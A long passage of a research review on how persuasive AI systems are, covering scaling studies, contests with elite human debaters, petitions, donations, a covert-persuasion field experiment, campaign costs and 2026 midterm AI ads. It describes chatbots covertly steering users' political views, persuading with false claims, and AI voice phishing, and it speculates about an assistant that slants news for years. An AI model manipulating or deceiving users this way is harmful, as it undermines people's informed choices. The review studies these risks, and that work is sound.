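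Much of that hint depends on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two largest models in the single-message study and the only ones with their developers' own post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues think this training is unlikely to have made them less persuasive, because both models wrote every message requested and a developer could hardly weaken persuasion without harming writing and argument in general. But post-training alone later made a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o, and a gap that large could account for much of the two models' shortfall.

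### Size is a poor stand-in for ability

The horizontal axis of these graphs is uncertain, because which model is larger can depend on whether size is measured by parameters or by training compute. Llama3-8B has little more than half as many parameters as Qwen1.5-14B, but its developer trained it on almost four times as much text, so training it took about twice the compute.

Researchers often have to guess the size or training compute of leading commercial models. The single-message study assumed 300 billion parameters for its two largest models, while unconfirmed reports suggest about 1.7 trillion. With the higher figure, the curves that level off have a clearer advantage in fit over the others, because the same modest effect then comes from much bigger models. In the Science experiments, the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is based on industry insiders' remarks that OpenAI used about ten times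 as much compute as for GPT-4.

Even exact figures for a model's size would not measure its ability. Chen and colleagues cite a rise in the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, from 1% in June 2024 to 41% in December 2025. Developers achieved gains like this partly through better training methods, so ability can rise much faster than size. If persuasiveness depends on ability, a forecast based on size alone will be too low.

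Grok 4's weak results in persuasion suggest that mathematical ability may not be the kind that matters for persuasion. We also can't measure the trend by comparing Chen and colleagues' two experiments, because in August 2025 their chatbots argued one fixed side of each question with everybody, and in November they argued only with people who disagreed.

### A short message leaves little room for skill

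Test results can also flatten because the test is too easy. In an exam on long division, a good pupil and a professor of mathematics both get full marks. Arguing for a policy in 200 words may be similar. There is space for only a few points, the reader can't raise objections, and any competent writer will find the main arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that larger models may have persuasive abilities that such a short text can't reveal.

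If that were the whole explanation, size should matter more in conversation, where a model has to respond to the other person. The two studies don't show clearly whether it does. In conversation, models with identical post-training gained 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute if the amount of training text stays fixed, and a hundred times if the text grows in proportion. Ten times the parameters should therefore add between 1.8 and 3.7 points in conversation, a range that includes the 2.9 points found for single messages.

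A curve fitted to one set of issues and people can also give poor predictions for another. When Hackenburg and colleagues plotted each issue separately in the first version of the single-message study, messages about affirmative action had small effects and gained little from larger models, while messages about veterans' healthcare had much larger effects and gained more. Across issues, a tenfold increase in model size added an average of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The audience matters too. In Chen and colleagues' November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for the two policies by 26 percentage points among their opponents but lowered it by only 12 among their supporters.

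### A scale that ends at 100

A 0–100 scale itself limits how large a measured effect can be. If the control group averages 50, no persuader can have an average effect above 50 points, and if it averages 80, the limit is 20. A person who starts at 95 can move up by only five points, however good the argument.

This can make steady improvement look like a ceiling. Suppose each new model halves the distance between people's opinion and full agreement. Starting from 50, three successive models would bring them to 75, 87.5 and 93.75. The gains are 25, 12.5 and 6.25 points, so progress seems to be running out on a graph, even though each model closes the same share of the remaining gap. The Bayesian voter from the discussion of firm opinions shows the same pattern. The first seven pieces of evidence took that voter to 87%, but seven more of equal strength would add only another 13 points, because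 that was nearly all the doubt left.

Real participants do move less when they start closer to the top of the agreement scale. In the Science experiments, the most persuasive conversations had a much larger effect on people who initially disagreed than on participants overall. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. They suggest that limited room on the scale may explain part of the difference.

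The end of the scale probably did not cause the flattening in the scaling studies, though. For the single messages and the first set of conversations, the researchers deliberately chose issues on which average opinion was moderate, which left room for effects several times larger than the ones they found. The end of the scale will become a more serious problem if future models move people by 30 or 40 points.

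### Better training lifts the whole curve

The forecasts in the first table vary only the size of the model and keep a, the starting level, fixed. A better training method can raise a. According to the formula, matching the 3.5-point gain between the two versions of GPT-4o through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute. The best combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data beat the average conversation in the Science experiments by 6.5 points, a gain that would take roughly 12,000 times the compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also think their method of selecting replies could work better than it did, because it chose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy.

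Some of this may already have happened. In the 2026 experiments, a set of mostly newer models moved people by 13.9 points on average. According to the formula, going from 10.6 points to 13.9 would take about 120 times the compute. The comparison is rough, since the later conversations were longer, covered different issues and always used the instruction to give facts. Still, anyone who had used the curve to forecast the persuasiveness of AI systems in general, and not just the effect of size, would probably have guessed too low.

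Training for persuasion may have diminishing returns too. The reward model helped open models much more than commercial ones, which already had extensive post-training. Neither scaling study measured how persuasiveness grows as developers put more effort into this training, so we don't know the shape of that curve.

### Why the flattening still matters

Despite these problems, the pattern has appeared in both written messages and conversations, and among both Americans and Britons. The largest model in the single-message study was more than 4,000 times the size of the smallest, and compute varied by a factor of more than 60,000 in the Science experiments. The single-message result held when the researchers removed the smallest model and when they allowed for differences between model families. Forecasting for 100 times more compute is a modest extrapolation, since it extends the range tested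 in the Science experiments by less than half on a logarithmic scale. Size alone could produce a sudden leap in persuasiveness only if a pattern that has held over several tenfold increases broke.

Human psychology may also contribute to the flattening. Hackenburg and colleagues point to theories of communication, including Mercier's, that imply hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Their results are compatible with such a limit, but their experiments did not measure one.

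The two studies are not fully independent, because they share several researchers and recruited participants through the same online platform. Even so, given their results, a developer probably could not make a short political exchange much more persuasive just by building a bigger model and training it in the usual way.

### How to tell a maximum from slow growth

To test for a maximum, researchers would need results from several more tenfold increases in model size, with known compute and identical post-training. Under log scaling, each of the next three increases would add about 1.6 points. If persuasiveness were levelling off, the three gains might instead be 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 points. If the gains kept halving after that, all later increases together would add only another 0.4 points.

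Such a test would have to be large. In the 2026 experiments, about 1,000 conversations per group gave a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.2-point difference between a final gain of 1.6 and one of 0.4. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so reducing it to half a point would take about 9,000 conversations per model.

A plateau in that test would show that making models larger had stopped increasing their persuasive effect. To establish a hard ceiling, researchers would also have to find that the effect stayed the same when they changed the training, the instructions and the length of the conversation. If systems built in very different ways all stopped at the same level, while participants' answers could still move much further along the scale, the limit would probably lie in the listeners. In the Science experiments, better post-training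 and better instructions were still raising the effect, so most of the models tested there had not reached that limit.

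## Have AI systems passed the best human persuaders?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. If they are right, AI systems should catch up with skilled people and then stop improving. Until mid-2025, the evidence fitted this prediction, because language models and humans seemed about equally persuasive.

### Parity with older models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers experiments up to May 2025 that directly compared a language model with human persuaders. Seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference. An earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments on many kinds of AI communicators found that AI and humans did not differ in their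 effect on attitudes or behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

Hölbling and colleagues' average combines very different tests. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. The model, the format and the subject together accounted for about 82% of that extra variation, but three factors can fit 12 data points well by chance.

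### Chatbots arguing for real candidates

The next large experiments had no human persuaders, but they tested chatbots on the choice between candidates in a national election, where human campaigns have had some of their smallest effects. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited people before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 0–100 scale before and after chatting with an AI that argued for one of them, chosen at random. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

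The table compares people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. The last column shows the percentage of the first group who said afterward that they would vote for that candidate, minus the percentage of the second group who said the same.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points) | Gap when chatbots avoided facts | Gap in voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
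| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps are larger than the effect of any one chatbot, because the two groups heard opposite arguments and moved apart. If the two American chatbots were equally effective, each moved preferences by about 1.5 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the American effect was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) makes a similar comparison. But the average 2016 advertisement that Coppock and colleagues tested moved ratings of a candidate by a little over one point on a 0–100 scale, so the chatbots' lead is modest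 once we halve the gap. The lead looks larger for voting intentions, which rose during a conversation by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, compared with 0.7 for the average advertisement, though the chatbot figures have no control group.

The Canadian and Polish gaps were more than three times the American one. The experiments differed in timing and design, so the country may not be the cause. But chatbots seem to follow the same pattern as human campaigners, who are most persuasive when voters have no party label to go by. Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people. Among those without strong views, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than people who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for it were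 14.8 points more supportive than a control group.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in the 2026 experiments mentioned earlier. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 people taking part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chatbot that discussed something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. After the conversation, participants rated the policy again. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to rely on information.

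The human persuaders came from four groups. Random laypeople provided a baseline. To find gifted amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited back roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The best performers in every group except the laypeople could win up to £1,000.

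| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

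The first four leads use AI's average across three experiments, about 12.9 points, while the last compares people within a single experiment. All five are statistically significant. AI also led on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

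AI systems moved similar listeners further than the human persuaders did on the same issues, although the human results alone would have suggested a ceiling. The best tenth of a large tournament beat random laypeople by 2.5 points, and some of the world's best debaters beat those winners by only about one point. Individuals within each group also differed little, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. From these data alone, someone might have put the limit of a 14-minute text conversation at around ten points.

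A few exceptional people could still be more persuasive than AI, even if most are not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below AI's average in those experiments. Each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the researchers adjusted uncertain estimates towards the group average, which can hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI's average, but chance alone could produce about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI.

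In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points, so relying too heavily on facts doesn't explain why the humans lost either.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

One way Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap was to invite the debaters back and give them a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

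In the restricted version described earlier, the researchers also slowed the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, about 54 words every 95 seconds. This removed its whole lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

So at human speed and length, these AI systems were about as persuasive as well-prepared world-class debaters, and their advantage came from producing much more text. That advantage is real, since an AI can use its speed wherever people read text on a screen, but the experiment may exaggerate it. Participants could not paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A political campaign could prepare answers to common objections and let its staff send them instantly.

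People who talked to the restricted AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. They also found the restricted AI more human. This is consistent with the restriction mainly removing information and having less effect on rapport.

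### How many claims can a reader take in?

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, much as it had with model size. This relation accounted for 89% of the differences between the groups, and it fitted about as well for humans alone and for AI alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

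The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers never varied it on its own. The tie between the coached debaters and the restricted AI also fits this relation poorly. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, from about three per conversation to between four and five, yet they matched an AI that made about 12. Their claims may have been better chosen, or something else in their messages may have helped.

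False claims seem to have worked as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. People in these conversations mostly could not judge what they heard, an ability that Mercier's open vigilance depends on.

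If more claims mean more persuasion, the number of claims a reader can take in could set a limit. A rough calculation suggests how close that limit might be. If persuasion follows a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive, so each doubling added about 2.6 points. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take nearly four more doublings, or more than 500 claims in total.

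The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, those words take eight of the conversation's 14 minutes to read. Twice as many would take 16 minutes, and the 500 claims would take nearly two hours unless the AI expressed them more briefly. The AI in these experiments was therefore probably within one or two doublings of the most a person could read in one short sitting. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter, in which case the curve might flatten sooner.

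How much this limit matters depends on why claims persuade, which the researchers could not determine. If each claim persuades a little, a reader who stops absorbing claims stops being persuaded further. If more claims only raise the chance that one of them suits the reader, an AI that knew the reader well could make that claim first and skip the rest. If people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, they don't need to absorb them to be persuaded. Reading speed would firmly limit persuasion within one conversation only in the first case, and even then an AI could continue the next day.

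### Phone calls

Speech removes most of the AI's speed advantage. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a three-minute call has room for about 450 words between both speakers. Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University led an experiment that tested AI under these conditions with about 4,300 American adults. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reported its publication in the journal PNAS in December 2026.

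Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment run in May and June 2025. Participants answered questions about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor, then took a call from an AI about one of the two. The AI used GPT-4o and one of 14 synthetic voices. In a call of two or three minutes, it asked for the person's position and gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, the calls shifted opinions towards the position the AI argued for, and more on defence than on aid. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

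The researchers mainly wanted to know whether men's voices are more persuasive than women's. Overall they were not, although *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive when used to argue for positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The experiment compared AI voices with one another, not with human callers, so it shows that AI can persuade by phone but not whether it persuades better than people.

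AI has also been compared with humans on a different task, voice scams. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* that criminals used to need a person on every call. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of six AI voice models on 4,100 people. Up to 36% of participants said they would or might fall for the scam. Some models matched human callers in many experiments and occasionally beat them. This looks more like the tie between debaters and the slowed AI than like AI's clear lead in unrestricted text.

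### Signatures and donations

A persuader who wants power needs people to do more than move a slider on a survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website and entered a name and an email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

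The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was not distinguishable from zero, either across these eight strategies (0.18) or across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (0.05).

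This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correlation is hard to estimate from 8 or 15 points. The strategies also all raised signing by similar amounts, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. Another analysis, which they call exploratory, explains the difference better. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not yet support the petition, and the effect on signing among people who already did. The AI was changing some people's minds and getting others to act on what they already thought, so a limit on how far opinions can move might not limit how many people an AI can get to act.

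The last of the four experiments comparing AI with human experts also measured action. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 of its canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

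Narayanan and Kapoor object to such tests because people often donate a bonus of their own accord. The control group partly addresses this objection by showing how much people gave without a fundraiser's appeal. But the stakes were still tiny, since participants gave up at most a pound they had just received, for a cause most people consider good. The canvassers also had to type, which is not how they usually work. An AI that can raise an extra 15 pence for children in need may be no better than a human at getting someone to risk a job or break the law.

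### What remains after ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) and was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant.

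That leaves about 14% of the AI's original effect. In earlier experiments with GPT-4o, the same team, Hackenburg and colleagues, found that roughly 40% remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades early and a small part lasts much longer.

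The evidence on how long chatbots' effects on votes last is less clear. Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month later and reported that about a third of the effect had persisted, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change. When they directly compared people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates, 26% of the gap in candidate preference remained, and this remaining gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

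The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked how much they would donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

The small effect that remained after ten months helps answer the objection that participants just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since people have little reason to keep that up for so long. Theories of persuasion predict that changes in opinion fade faster when people have not thought hard about the arguments, and the AI's long, rapid messages left little time for thought. The researchers were therefore surprised that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

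All these results come from one conversation, or from a few on different subjects. An AI that people consult every day could repeat its case before the effect wore off. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated open persuasion would add up, although *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla and colleagues, 2026) found very little effect from a chatbot that argued covertly.

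### Room above the human range

The contest with experts is evidence against the view that humans are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversation. The AI moved listeners further than any tested group of humans had. Even if it did so merely by typing faster, the source of its advantage matters less to the question of a ceiling than how far listeners moved. The debaters stayed at eight to ten points mainly because of how much they could write in 14 minutes, not because the people they were writing to had a fixed resistance.

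These experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, because no participant stood to lose more than a few pounds. Linch requires a superhuman persuader to be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. The AI systems clearly meet that standard for speed and volume of information, but when tested at human speed, they showed no sign of choosing better arguments than the coached debaters.

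The experiments may also not have included the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor writing to a patient, or someone writing to an old friend, already has trust that no debater could earn in fifteen minutes. Nobody has yet tested an AI against persuaders like these, or tested an AI that has had years to earn the same trust.

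## Do the effects found in experiments appear in ordinary life?

In nearly all the AI experiments described so far, the researchers recruited people and arranged the conversation. Outside a study, a persuader has to wait for someone to start talking and for the right subject to come up. A field experiment published in November 2026 tested how much difference this makes.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

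Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for an eight-week study. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

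Stubborn participants can't explain the small effect, because chatbots were assigned at random and the people whose chatbot argued with them openly moved 21 points, about twenty times as far. That is slightly more than the 12 to 19 points that Chen and colleagues found in late 2025 among people who disagreed with the chatbot. So the experiment gives no sign of a hard ceiling.

Two months of hidden arguments may have had no effect. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Even at the upper end of that margin, the hidden arguments would have had only a third of the effect of one open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

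### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Perhaps the policy rarely came up, or the hidden arguments were weak when it did. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot. If only 50 of them mention the policy, and the chatbot persuades those 50 as well as it would in an open conversation, about ten people will change their answer, a shift of 1 percentage point. The result would be the same if all 1,000 mentioned the policy but the hidden arguments were only a twentieth as persuasive.

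The researchers can't distinguish these explanations by comparing the three groups. They would have needed a group that had to discuss the policy with a chatbot making hidden arguments, or a group whose chatbot argued openly but only when the user raised the policy. Comparing users who mentioned the policy with those who didn't would be a poor substitute, because people who discuss economics with a chatbot probably know more about politics and are harder to persuade.

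A large part of the answer is probably that people rarely ask a chatbot about any one economic policy. The effect of each hidden argument would also have faded over time. If it faded as quickly as the effect of GPT-4o's arguments did in earlier experiments, a hidden argument from the first week would have lost more than half its effect by the eighth.

A chatbot that hides its aim can slip a point into an answer about something else, but it can't discuss that point for a quarter of an hour and make 37 factual claims about it. Secrecy may also gain it little. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by 9 points. Asking the AI to be brief, which cut its share of a conversation from 1,226 words to 588, made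 no clear difference either. The effect shrank only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. If persuasion on economic policy works the same way, hidden arguments will fail mainly when they are too short or vague to contain real evidence.

The experiment covered one policy, and the chatbot addressed it only after users mentioned it. A company or an AI that controlled an assistant could make it raise the subject first, slant its news summaries, or focus on people who ask it how to vote. This could continue for years, among users who had come to rely on the assistant. Nobody has tested whether such methods would work better, or whether users would notice and stop using the assistant.

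### The price of a conversation

A year and a half earlier, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had tried to measure the exposure limit in dollars. They asked whether a campaign would persuade more voters per dollar with chatbots or with ordinary advertising, including the cost of getting people's attention.

Chen and colleagues began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In one, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher describing good students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Both increased support for letting such students pay the lower local fees. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. In the other experiment, which covered three issues, a newer Claude was no more persuasive than campaign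 advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers therefore assumed that either format would have a lasting effect of 5 points on people who paid attention.

Viewers outside experiments often don't pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of the video's effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. If 1% of the effect remains, the advertisement persuades one viewer in 2,000.

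To find out what a chatbot conversation costs, researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, first for no pay and then for a dollar. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

| Method | Cost per showing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
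| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep 1% of its effect outside the survey and the chatbot would keep all of its own, an assumption they list as a limitation. If the video kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots. The researchers also counted anyone who typed a single statement as having had a full conversation, while the typical participant in their experiments took four turns. If we count only the paid Meta users who made at least two statements, their cost rises from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

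The harsh treatment of the video may be fair. The study of American counties described earlier implied that television advertising costs campaigns about $365 per vote gained, far more than $7. But a vote for a candidate is harder to win than agreement with a policy on tuition fees, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

The recruitment figures depend less on assumptions. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them, about one in 113, typed at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

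Models have improved since then. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer chatbots clearly outperformed campaign advertisements. That lowers the cost of each persuaded voter, but it doesn't get the other 112 people to start a conversation with a chatbot.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns had a strong incentive to make AI persuasion work in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but Tadepalli looks for signs that they succeeded and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly.

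The spending figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. In early September, its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements that campaigns had "generated or enhanced" with AI. By mid-October, total spending had reached $137 million. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the final total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections. It also reports that groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of the advertisements, though their share of the spending may differ.

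The total is small compared with other political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October. AI advertisements for the whole election cost about two-fifths of that.

The count also includes advertisements that used AI only to improve the pictures. A 30-second spot with an AI-made image of an opponent has no more room for argument than any other 30-second spot. It lacks the features that made chatbots persuasive in the experiments, such as replies to the listener's objections and a great deal of information. So if these advertisements failed, that is evidence about using AI to produce advertisements cheaply, and only weak evidence about AI's ability to persuade.

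### Reading an election result

Tadepalli's most ambitious evidence comes from the polls. If AI messages had changed minds, Tadepalli might expect a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This inference is weak because many other things affect both elections and polls. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms. Polls can miss in either direction because supporters of one side are less willing to answer, or because pollsters misjudge who will vote. In the study of American counties, even the largest swings in television airtime moved the vote for president or governor by less than 1.5 points. If AI advertisements had an effect of that size, nobody could detect it inside a four-point polling error.

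The timing also limits what polling errors can show. Campaigns had already spent $80 million on AI advertisements by early September, so polls taken in October would have picked up any effect those advertisements had by then. Only a change in the last few days would appear as a polling error.

If James Talarico's victory in the Texas Senate race shows that deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes, don't persuade, it shows equally well that ordinary advertising doesn't, which contradicts the county evidence. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Talarico, the Democrat, was one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes. Republicans had also outspent Democrats on Senate advertising of every kind for several weeks, and in early October only 27% of the spending in the Texas race was on the Democratic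 side.

The AI advertisements may even have lost Republicans votes. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were avoiding AI advertisements and using Republicans' as proof that the party "doesn't care about the truth". If that worked, the advertisements turned some voters against Republicans, and the election result would not show how persuasive they were to the people who believed them.

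The result does make a huge effect unlikely. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans ten points, some other cause would have had to lose them well over ten, and someone would probably have noticed. Tadepalli cites campaigns' admissions that the advertisements were not very effective, and the Republican strategists in Javaid's report say campaigns are still learning and have much left to try. These opinions add little, because political professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite.

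### Text messages from chatbots

Several campaigns in 2026 used a tool much closer to the chatbots in the experiments. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, and the model then texts them. It can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use it to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican district in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

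Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is between 170 and 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. The response rate is of the same order of magnitude as the one in 113 that Chen and colleagues got from Meta, even though they were offering a dollar and this campaign was texting strangers about politics.

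The response rate can't establish Tadepalli's conclusion that the texts "didn't work", because it measures exposure and not the effect on the people who replied. Only a comparison with a control group could show whether any of them changed their minds. An hour of texting, even with long gaps, could be a more serious conversation than the nine to 14 minutes in the large experiments. A single campaign also may not be typical, and some campaigns used the chatbots mainly to gather information.

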